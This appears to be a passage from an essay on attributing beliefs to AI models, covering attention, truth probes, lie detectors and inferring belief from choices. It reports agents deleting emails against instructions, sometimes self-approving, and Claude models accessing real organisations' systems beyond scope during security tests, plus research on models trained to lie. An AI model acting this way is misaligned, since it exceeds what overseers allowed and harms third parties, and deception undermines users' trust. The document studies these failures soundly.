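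Attention weights show how one step mixed the information available to it, but they don't measure how much the model used each piece. A small weight can go with a large effect, because a weight of 0.03 on a value of 40 contributes 1.2, while a weight of 0.75 on a value of 0.1 contributes only 0.075. The instruction may also have had its effect earlier. If the agent wrote "I will wait for approval" in its plan, later steps can draw on the plan and give almost no weight to the original instruction. Nor does a large weight show that the text affected the action, since later layers may not use what it contributed. To find out whether the instruction affected the action, a researcher has to change or remove it and see what the model does. That test can still mislead when the instruction appears twice, for the same reason that it was hard to say which of Clouseau's two beliefs led him to his conclusion.

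The position of text in the input also matters. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues found that models were usually best at using information from the beginning or end of a long input and worse at using information from the middle. Wang and colleagues found a different pattern for instructions that had to survive compaction. In one set of agent records, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the instructions at the top of the record, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the bottom. Halving the length of the record raised the figure for the top to 59% but hardly changed the figure for the bottom. Wang and colleagues suggest that retention depends on the distance between an instruction and the request for a summary, which comes at the end.

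Liu and colleagues tested whether models could find information, and Wang and colleagues tested what went into a summary. But in both studies, the text was in the input and its position affected whether the model used it. "Overlooked" seems the right word for this, as it is for Ben, who missed the cheaper fare two lines down.

### When something else outweighs the instruction

In 13 of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the script had just repeated the instruction. In some of these, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In others, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. When an agent asks for confirmation, the instruction has affected what it writes, even though it hasn't stopped the deletion, so the agent hasn't simply overlooked the instruction.

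Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar effect when it investigated incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. According to its assessment, published in September 2026, researchers returned to points in one of these runs where Claude Mythos 5 was about to do something harmful. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then let the model continue. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the input, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and 40% when three did. It never stopped without a reminder.

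The reminder was only three turns back in a run of nearly 1,900 actions, so it is unlikely to have been buried in the way that Liu and colleagues studied. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity overrides the instruction. The 40% shows that the reminder still had some influence at that distance, but not what happened in the other 60% of runs. The reminder may have made the model less inclined to continue in all of those runs, but not enough to stop it, or it may have had no effect in some.

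"Ignored" is the nearest everyday word, but it suggests that someone noticed the instruction and chose not to follow it. An instruction can be outweighed without any such choice. Norman's drivers intend to stop at the fish shop but miss the turning because they follow a stronger habit, without deciding to ignore their intention.

### Taking a real system for a simulated one

Anthropic had first reported three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The report claims that the models took real systems for parts of a simulated exercise. As evidence, it cites the prompts, which had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a mistake in the setup. It also cites the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked, in which they described what they found as part of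 the exercise. The report makes a partial exception for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and continued.

In September Anthropic withdrew the stronger claims, saying that it should not have relied only on the models' statements about their beliefs. The new evidence suggests that the three models went wrong in different ways.

Opus 4.7 seems to have made a mistake about permission. When researchers interrupted the run to ask whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the share of reruns in which it engaged the system, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. This is close to the fourth explanation, except that the model had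 no explicit instruction to misapply, because the prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope.

The internal research model fits the fifth explanation best. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real or a replica, and concluded it was a replica. Late in the run it recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the system was real, and never when the statement was that the system was simulated. These statements strongly affected what the model did, as one would expect if a mistaken belief had been guiding it.

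Mythos 5 is the hardest to describe. It said repeatedly that it was in a simulation. But when researchers showed each result from the run by itself to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. At one point in the run, adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said the system was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. It was also about twice as likely to admit that it might be doing real harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% against 13%).

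If Mythos 5 had continued only because it believed that nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it continue less often. But it may still have thought a simulation more likely, and perhaps only certainty would have stopped it. This has some support, since a flat statement that the system was on the public internet always stopped it from continuing by the same route. However, a person who would carry on unless certain that the system was real is reckless as well as mistaken. Anthropic also uses the word "reckless", and adds that the model's reasoning was biased in favour of continuing. Readings of the model's activations suggested unspoken doubts, but Anthropic treats these readings as inconclusive.

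### Blame and the choice of word

When people fail to do something, saying "I forgot" rather than giving another explanation affects how much others blame them. In *Forgetting and blame*, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) ran seven experiments in which 6,181 participants judged people who had failed to meet an obligation. Participants ordinarily assigned more blame to people who said they had forgotten. They tended to think that the person could and should have prevented the lapse, and these judgments statistically accounted for the extra blame. Forgetting did reduce blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder.

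In an earlier set of studies, *Responsibility for forgetting*, Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019) found that a forgetful person's stress affected how responsible others held them, but the care they took over the forgotten action did not. Taking care over an action may not be the same as making an effort to remember it, so this result need not conflict with the later one.

Both studies concern judgments about people, so they don't show that an AI agent, or the company that made it, would receive more blame if someone said that the agent forgot. But they suggest asking who could have prevented the failure. When compaction drops an instruction, the model that later deletes the emails can't restore it, because it never received it, but the people who design the agent can make this less likely. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy users' standing instructions into a separate list, which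 the program added back after each compaction. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions, and the main model then complied in 93–96% of the test questions. Saying only that "the agent forgot" can make such a failure sound like the agent's lapse, when it came from the way someone built the program.

Saying that an agent "mistakenly believed" something tends to shift blame away from it, because people often excuse those who act on an honest and reasonable mistake. In July, Anthropic said that its models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after withdrawing its strong claims about what the models believed, it called the same actions misaligned.

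## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Anthropic withdrew its stronger claims about what its models had believed because those claims were based on what the models wrote. Reading beliefs from activations would avoid relying on a model's own account. Researchers have been trying to do this since at least 2022, but several early methods turned out to detect something other than belief.

### Training a probe on labelled statements

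Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced one early method in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", each labeled true or false. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from a language model's activations at one layer, without giving the probe the text itself.

Such a probe usually reads the activations for the end of the statement, because information in these models flows only forwards through the text. The activations for "Tripoli" can't depend on "Libya", for example. Researchers often choose a fairly late layer because they assume a model has to process a sentence's grammar and meaning before it can register whether the sentence is true.

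Azaria and Mitchell trained on five subjects at a time and tested on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning only about cities. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got accuracies of 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and the layer. They then noticed that the statements contained hardly any negations, so they wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

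| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The extra training covered the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Even so, the probes did only a little better than guessing, which would give about 50%.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so whenever it was right about the original, it would be wrong about the negation. If it got 82% of the originals right, it would get about 18% of the negations right. The actual score on negations was 37%, between that 18% and the 50% expected from guessing, so these probes seem to have partly detected whether the earth and orbiting the sun go together, whether or not the sentence contained "not".

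Later work found that how well probes handle negation depends on the layer they read. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements separate true from false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes rank negated statements almost exactly backwards, and they get them right only in the middle layers. Perhaps the model hasn't combined "not" with the rest of the sentence before then. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, though, so reading too early a layer can't explain what went wrong in their tests. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

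### Looking for truth without labels

People can label only statements whose truth they know, and they sometimes make mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is right. They recorded the model's activations for each text, then subtracted the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and did the same for the "No" texts. They did this so that the final word alone wouldn't separate the two groups.

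They then fitted a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Fitting makes this sum as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + (min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻))²

The first term expresses the consistency condition, that the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second expresses the confidence condition, that one of them should be close to 0. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the two terms add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would be consistent, but the second term would add 0.25.

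The formula doesn't show which end of the scale stands for truth. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and reported the better score, which therefore can't fall below 50%. Their probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

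A small test with misleading prompts bears more directly on belief. Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions before the real one, which led the model UnifiedQA to imitate the errors. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would expect this if the model still computed the right answer while giving the wrong one. However, the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the result depends mainly on UnifiedQA.

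### Other properties that meet the same conditions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the conditions set by Burns and colleagues, who had thought that few features of a model other than truth would. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if the question contains the letter *q*, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms are zero.

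The proof shows only that such a probe is possible, and training might never find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on the model Chinchilla 70B. In one, they gave the model film reviews with "positive" or "negative" as the answer and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

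Farquhar and colleagues also ran a more natural experiment, in which the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. The researchers caution that these probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the probes had to classify new texts on which she had given no opinion. Almost half the probes got the companies wrong, as Alice had, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

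Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on plain statements and their negations. The probes met both conditions well but got only 50–57% right. At the last layer, the probes gave an average of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one. They had learned to detect "not", although subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this.

Better preparation of the data might fix that, but characters like Alice are a deeper problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent what many people believe, because this helps them predict what those people will write. A conspiracy theorist's opinions can be about as consistent as a scientist's, so consistency alone isn't enough to identify which set of opinions, if any, is the model's own.

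### Why a high score is not enough

Labels rule out Banana and Shed, but researchers can label only settled matters with confidence. "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices" won't do. On settled matters, truth tends to coincide with other properties:

| Statement | True? | Commonly said? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No |
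| Bats are blind | No | Yes |
| Thallium has the atomic number 81 | Yes | Rarely |

If the test contains only statements like the first two, a probe that detects what people commonly say will score as well as one that detects truth. More statements like the last two would help to tell these probes apart. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might detect, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community.

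They would not separate truth from belief. That requires statements about which the model is mistaken, but the probe is trained on labels that record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it. Suppose the model believes that bats are blind. A probe that correctly read this belief would be marked wrong, and training would adjust it until it classified the statement as false. If 10% of the model's beliefs on some test are false, a perfect reader of its beliefs would score 90%. A probe that scores 97% must disagree with the model about at least 7% of the statements, so it reads the model's beliefs less accurately despite its higher score.

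Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who predicts share prices by asking an uncle who always gets them wrong and predicting the opposite. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own forecasts. How a model uses the information that a probe extracts therefore matters for finding out what the model believes.

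### Changing the activations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a model uses the information their probe detects. They subtracted the model's average activations over many false statements from its average over many true ones, and took the result as a direction for truth. Adding this direction to the activations for a false statement makes them more like those for a true one, and subtracting it does the reverse.

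Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction in its activations by asking it whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true or false, altering the activations along that direction, and seeing how the probabilities of "True" and "False" change. If the model's answers systematically get worse, that is evidence that it was using the direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded from their experiments that sufficiently large models compute whether statements are true and represent this along a line in their activations.

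Altering a model's answer may not alter its belief, since the change might only make the word "False" more likely. Chalmers describes a similar experiment in which it is easier to see what should follow from the change. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and found that a probe could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece on a certain square read as white, the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white piece there. A comparable test for belief might alter the activations for "Umbrellas keep people dry" and check whether the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

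The evidence is also weaker if a statement's wording reveals whether it is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's published scores with those of a classifier that uses only words and short phrases. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations classified negated statements about Spanish words with 96% accuracy in one version of Llama 2 and 99% in a larger one. The classifier got 50%, so wording can't explain the probes' success.

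It may explain one of their failures. When the training statements compared numbers by "larger than" and the test statements by "smaller than", the classifier got 0% right. It could have learned that true statements begin with the larger number, but true "smaller than" statements begin with the smaller one. The probe of the smaller model got 7%, so it may have learned something similar. The probe of the larger model got 55%, hardly better than guessing.

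### Transfer from one subject to another

Results from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three fairly small models and found that a probe trained on one task often fails on others. The truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and found that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but on only some existing tests of honesty. A probe trained on all the material did well on all of it.

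The two results are compatible. Suppose three of a model's activations matter. They are (1, 3, 0) for true statements about cities and (1, 0, 3) for true statements about numbers, with the signs reversed for false statements. The difference between true and false is (2, 6, 0) for cities and (2, 0, 6) for numbers. These directions are almost at right angles, and a probe trained on cities will rely mainly on the second activation, which contains only noise when the statement is about numbers. But the first activation alone separates true from false in both subjects, and a probe trained on both can find it. So a probe's failure to transfer from one subject to another doesn't show that the model has no common representation of truth.

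A probe trained on every available subject is hard to test because no new subject remains to show whether it transfers. Transfer also depends on how the model was trained. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, after developers had turned the model into a chatbot, probes transferred less well between the paper's five kinds of truth and sycophantic lying, where a model falsely agrees with the user.

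Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal, as people do even though evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing. They are replying to critics who conclude that a network can't represent truth because it was trained to predict words. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way in which such training could lead a network to represent truth. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so a network can predict what comes next better if it registers whether the text has been accurate so far. The paper's one-layer network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

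If truth directions arise like this in large models, they do not obviously amount to belief. The network needs stored facts to recognise a false text, which is some reason to credit it with beliefs. But it then uses its classification of the text, and may do so to continue a false text with more falsehoods.

### Four standards for one probe

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), by the same two philosophers, sets out four standards for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Marks and Tegmark's probe is a good test case for these standards because other researchers have examined it closely.

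*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that beliefs can be false, but they think that beliefs should help to explain why a model succeeds, and that its mistakes are easier to recognise once one can identify what it gets right. The probe meets this standard well on statements like those it was trained on, and its success with negated translations also counts in its favour.

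*Coherence* concerns how the scores for different statements fit together. A statement and its negation should get opposite scores, and rewording a statement shouldn't change its score. This applies even when nobody knows the answer, so if the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars gets a high score, the claim that it has an odd number should get a low one. Marks and Tegmark's probe handles negation when its training data includes negated statements. But someone who believes that seven is larger than two should also believe that two is smaller than seven, and the probe trained on "larger than" statements doesn't carry over to "smaller than" statements. Training on both might help, though other pairs could still cause trouble.

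*Uniformity* requires that one decoding method work across subjects. The evidence for it is mixed, and Herrmann and Levinstein took some of Marks and Tegmark's results as weak evidence against it. They regard this standard as partly practical. A model that tracked the truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use a probe to find out what it believed about a new subject. If researchers learned where to look for each kind of statement, however, they could count that procedure as a single method.

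*Use* requires the model to draw on the representation when it works out what to write, as a person draws on a belief. Marks and Tegmark's intervention supports this for one task, judging statements true or false. Use is harder to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on other things, such as the model's aims. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive both do better with true beliefs, but they will write different things.

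By these standards, the probe has detected something more like belief than the early methods did. Dispositionalists would deny that a belief needs an internal representation, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories don't require one. They look inside language models for practical reasons, because a model's behaviour provides less evidence of belief than a person's does, and its activations are much easier to inspect than a person's brain.

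### From active concepts to a log of thoughts

Someone has to supply the statements that a truth probe tests. Chalmers describes a more ambitious project that he calls thought logging, which would use the computational facts about an AI system to produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Since a system may have infinitely many implicit beliefs, Chalmers suggests restricting the log to occurrent attitudes or to the most significant ones. An ideal log would also show the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

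Existing methods are a partial solution. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 were active at any moment. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers thinks such units could provide an open-ended log of a model's concepts, because nobody has to decide in advance which ones to look for.

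A log of the concepts active in a model doesn't determine a log of its attitudes. Suppose the concepts *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy*, *France* and *lives in* are all active. The model may believe that Greg lives in Italy and Maria in France, or the other way round. Some units may also not stand for concepts that the model is applying. The autoencoder had a unit that was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but Claude may not have been applying the concept of sycophancy, just as people can flatter their boss without thinking about flattery.

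The computer scientists Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt addressed the problem of combination in 2024 with a method they called propositional probes. As Chalmers describes it, one probe finds the names in a text and another finds the countries. A third works out which name goes with which country, using an earlier finding that when a model combines two concepts, their activations share values in a special part of the activation space. The result is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

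This method is better than training a separate probe for every sentence about Greg. It also relies on a sign that the model itself has combined the concepts, whereas an ordinary probe might read *Greg* and *Italy* separately and combine them itself. But someone still has to decide in advance to look for names and countries. The method also doesn't show what attitude the model has to the proposition. If the text is a story, LivesIn(Greg, Italy) may record only what is true in the story, just as a reader can follow a novel without believing it.

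Written reasoning has the opposite strengths. When a model reasons in words before it answers, the text contains whole propositions and often the attitudes toward them, such as "I want to win" or "this is probably a trap". Chalmers objects that such text often misdescribes what led to the answer and leaves much out. Ideally, there would be an internal representation that a model could reliably put into words, and changing it would change what the model wrote.

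A representation that the model could report would be more like an occurrent judgment than one that only a probe could read, because people can usually report what they are thinking. But it might still not be a judgment, since a man can report that elephants are on his mind without judging anything about them. For the model to be judging that Greg lives in Italy, the representation would have to link Greg with Italy, mark this as accepted rather than just imagined, and affect more than the report, such as the language in which the model suggests greeting him. Conversely, some judgments may never be put into words. A fielder who runs to where a ball will land seems to have judged where that is, even though he can't say.

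### Checking a lie detector

Much of the interest in reading a model's beliefs comes from the hope of catching a model that deceives its users. To test a lie detector, researchers need replies that they already know to be lies or honest. A false reply could be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model believed. So researchers seem to need a way to identify the model's beliefs before they can validate the tool that is meant to identify them.

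A common solution is to define lies by their circumstances. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of transcripts in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This makes it unlikely that the model simply lacked the information. But a right answer on one occasion doesn't settle what someone believes on another, as the case of Ben shows, who would have told anyone at breakfast that the bridge was closed. A probe might also detect the instruction to deceive, and a model that follows such an instruction may be doing something quite different from a model that misleads people for reasons of its own.

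Role-play makes the labels even harder to interpret. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the answers to see whether the probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. That comparison is harder because a probe can't pass it by detecting that the model is playing a part. The failures fit what Farquhar and colleagues predicted about simulated characters.

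A detector of falsehoods would miss some deception even if it worked perfectly. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, a person who saw a friend both last week and this morning can mislead someone who asks about her by answering only "I saw her last week".

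Early thermometers posed the same validation problem. People made useful ones before they had any independent measure of temperature, by marking fixed points such as melting ice and comparing instruments with one another. For a language model, a fixed point might be a simple question, such as what the capital of Australia is, that the model answers correctly in every wording when nothing in the context favours a false answer. Researchers could then compare probes with the model's written reasoning and with its choices. But a thermometer that is accurate for melting ice and boiling water can be badly wrong in a furnace, and a probe that works on simple factual questions may similarly fail when a model is being deliberately deceptive.

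Another reply is to build models whose hidden beliefs are known. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to state the opposite of what they believed, and checked the hidden beliefs in their written reasoning and on tasks outside the training. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors he tested worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy when lies and honest replies count equally.

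Cooney points out that even that figure is partly an artefact, because he had selected beliefs that showed up in written reasoning. A belief that never appeared there would have failed his check, and the judge would probably have missed it too. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

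## Inferring a model's beliefs from its choices

Researchers can look for evidence of a model's beliefs in its choices as well as its activations. We often work out what people believe from what they do. If someone says the ice on a pond is safe but walks around the pond, we may doubt that she believes what she said. One detour proves little, because she may just dislike the cold, but many choices that fit the same opinion about the ice are good evidence of what she thinks.

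In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder apply this idea to language models by testing whether a single hidden number for each case, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different prompts about that case.

### Sixteen prompts for each case

Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of three domains.

| Domain | What the model receives | What it has to judge |
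|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient's details, such as age, diabetes and salt intake | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease |
| Werewolf, a game of secret roles | The game so far, as one player would see it | Whether a certain other player is a werewolf |
| Social science | The materials of a survey experiment | Whether the average outcome is higher in condition A than in condition B |

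Each model got 16 prompts about every case. In three of them, it had to state how likely the claim was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. In the other thirteen, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other twelve presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, one prompt has the rule that the patient should be screened if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. In a third, missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three whenever the probability is above one third.

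The nine models were Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder held out a fifth of the cases for testing. In each test case, they inferred the hidden number from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred the number from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

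### From a belief to a choice

To get from a belief to a decision, they used log-odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds. Their rule is

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β* [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

Here *z* is the degree of belief, *τ* is the threshold that the prompt sets, *α* is a general tendency to act, and *β* sets how sharply behaviour changes as the belief passes the threshold.

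Suppose the belief is 0.6, the threshold is one third and *α* is 0. The belief's odds are 1.5 and the threshold's are 0.5, so their ratio is 3. The model's odds of acting are this ratio raised to the power *β*. If *β* is 3, they are 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96. If *β* is 0.5, they are about 1.73 to 1, a probability of about 0.63.

| Belief | Chance of acting if *β* = 3 | Chance of acting if *β* = 0.5 |
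|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 41% |
| One third | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 63% |

A model with the higher *β* nearly follows a threshold, while the other model's belief has only a modest effect on what it does.

Smolin and Wilder used this rule to predict answers to kinds of prompt they had left out of the fitting. Their main analysis was more lenient because it gave each decision prompt its own *α* and *β* and ignored the threshold in the prompt. It could therefore predict a model's choices well even if the model used the wrong threshold, for example, if it was told to act at one third but consistently acted only above one half.

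### Why the rule must be restrictive

With no restrictions on the rule, a single number could encode any behaviour. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, a model's thirteen decisions about a patient become the digits of a number such as 0.1011001110100. This number reproduces every decision but has nothing to do with how likely the disease is. Smolin and Wilder ruled out such codes by requiring *β* to be positive, so that a higher number makes a yes more likely on every prompt. They also required the model's stated probability to equal the number on average.

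*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) supplied the theory behind these restrictions. The theory lets an agent's preferences depend on what it does and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's other details. Otherwise one could explain any choice, whatever the agent believed, by saying that it happens to like screening this particular patient.

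They also proved that if a near-rational agent reports its true belief, its choices can't reveal anything more about the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 20% chance of illness for each of 100 patients and screens 50 of them. If 15 of the screened patients are ill and only 5 of the others are, the model had information that its reports left out. Passing this test doesn't show that a report is a belief, because an agent that reports random probabilities and decides by coin toss would also pass. When Yamin and colleagues tested models on medical diagnosis, the stated probabilities left out information, but only a little for the strongest models.

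### How well one number predicted the answers

Smolin and Wilder found that, for highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions did much worse for weaker models. Neither using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one nor using a more flexible rule made a detectable difference.

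They then made the test harder by fitting the rule to two of the three ways of presenting a decision, or to two of the three domains, and predicting the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even when both the domain and the presentation were new, but became much worse for weaker models. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, so asking those models for the probability is a good way to measure the hidden number.

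A model's answers might agree only because they all depend on the same patient record. Two doctors who read the same file will often agree, and one doctor's estimates could be used to predict the other's decisions. Those estimates would then tell us more about the patient than about the doctor whose decisions they predict.

A second experiment helps with this problem. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, without asking them for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, DeepSeek might put the chance that Jamie is a werewolf near 30% after one line of reasoning and near 50% after another.

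They also gave the models all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. A model's answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. So the number is not just a property of the case. It may still depend on the text of the reasoning, since a person who read that text might have predicted the answers equally well.

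### When stated confidence and action come apart

Other researchers have found models that do not act on the confidence they state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points, and abstaining scored 0. A model with confidence *c* should therefore answer only if

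*c* ≥ *λ*/(1 + *λ*)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, the model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and if the penalty is 100 points, at least 99%. But the models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. With penalties of 10 or more on a set of very hard questions, DeepSeek V3.2 stated an average confidence of 85%, and only 18% of its decisions were the best ones given its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

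Smolin and Wilder tested DeepSeek V3.2 too, and the two results are compatible. A model that answers whenever its confidence is above 20% uses its confidence but ignores the penalty. Its choices would be predictable, though many would be bad. But when a model almost always answers, researchers have few abstentions to study and can't easily tell a very low threshold from none. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered, stated their confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. A model's stated confidence was more closely related to whether it stood by an answer than to whether the answer was right.

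Smolin and Wilder found a similar problem with thresholds. Weaker models did not keep to the thresholds in their prompts, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. This could reflect a dislike of risk rather than a change in belief. The strongest models kept closer to the instructed thresholds and behaved almost the same across the three presentations.

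Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger gaps in older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models how confident they were about future events, then showed them market odds and had them bet. The models bet on the side their stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Each model's bets changed little when the researchers changed how it was supposed to value its winnings. This suggests that something stable other than the stated confidence guided the bets.

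Some models may have bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely, regardless of the market price. If a model thinks an event is 70% likely and the market price implies 90%, it should bet against the event, even though it expects the event to happen. Pal and colleagues had checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but this check would not have revealed the mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

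They found similar gaps outside betting. Models often failed to use a reliable search tool when their confidence was low. When a user challenged their answers, some models dropped answers they were confident in but defended ones they doubted. Models whose confidence better matched their accuracy hardly acted more consistently. This is a good reason not to treat any one answer as the model's belief, and Smolin and Wilder instead treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the belief.

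### Representations and stable dispositions

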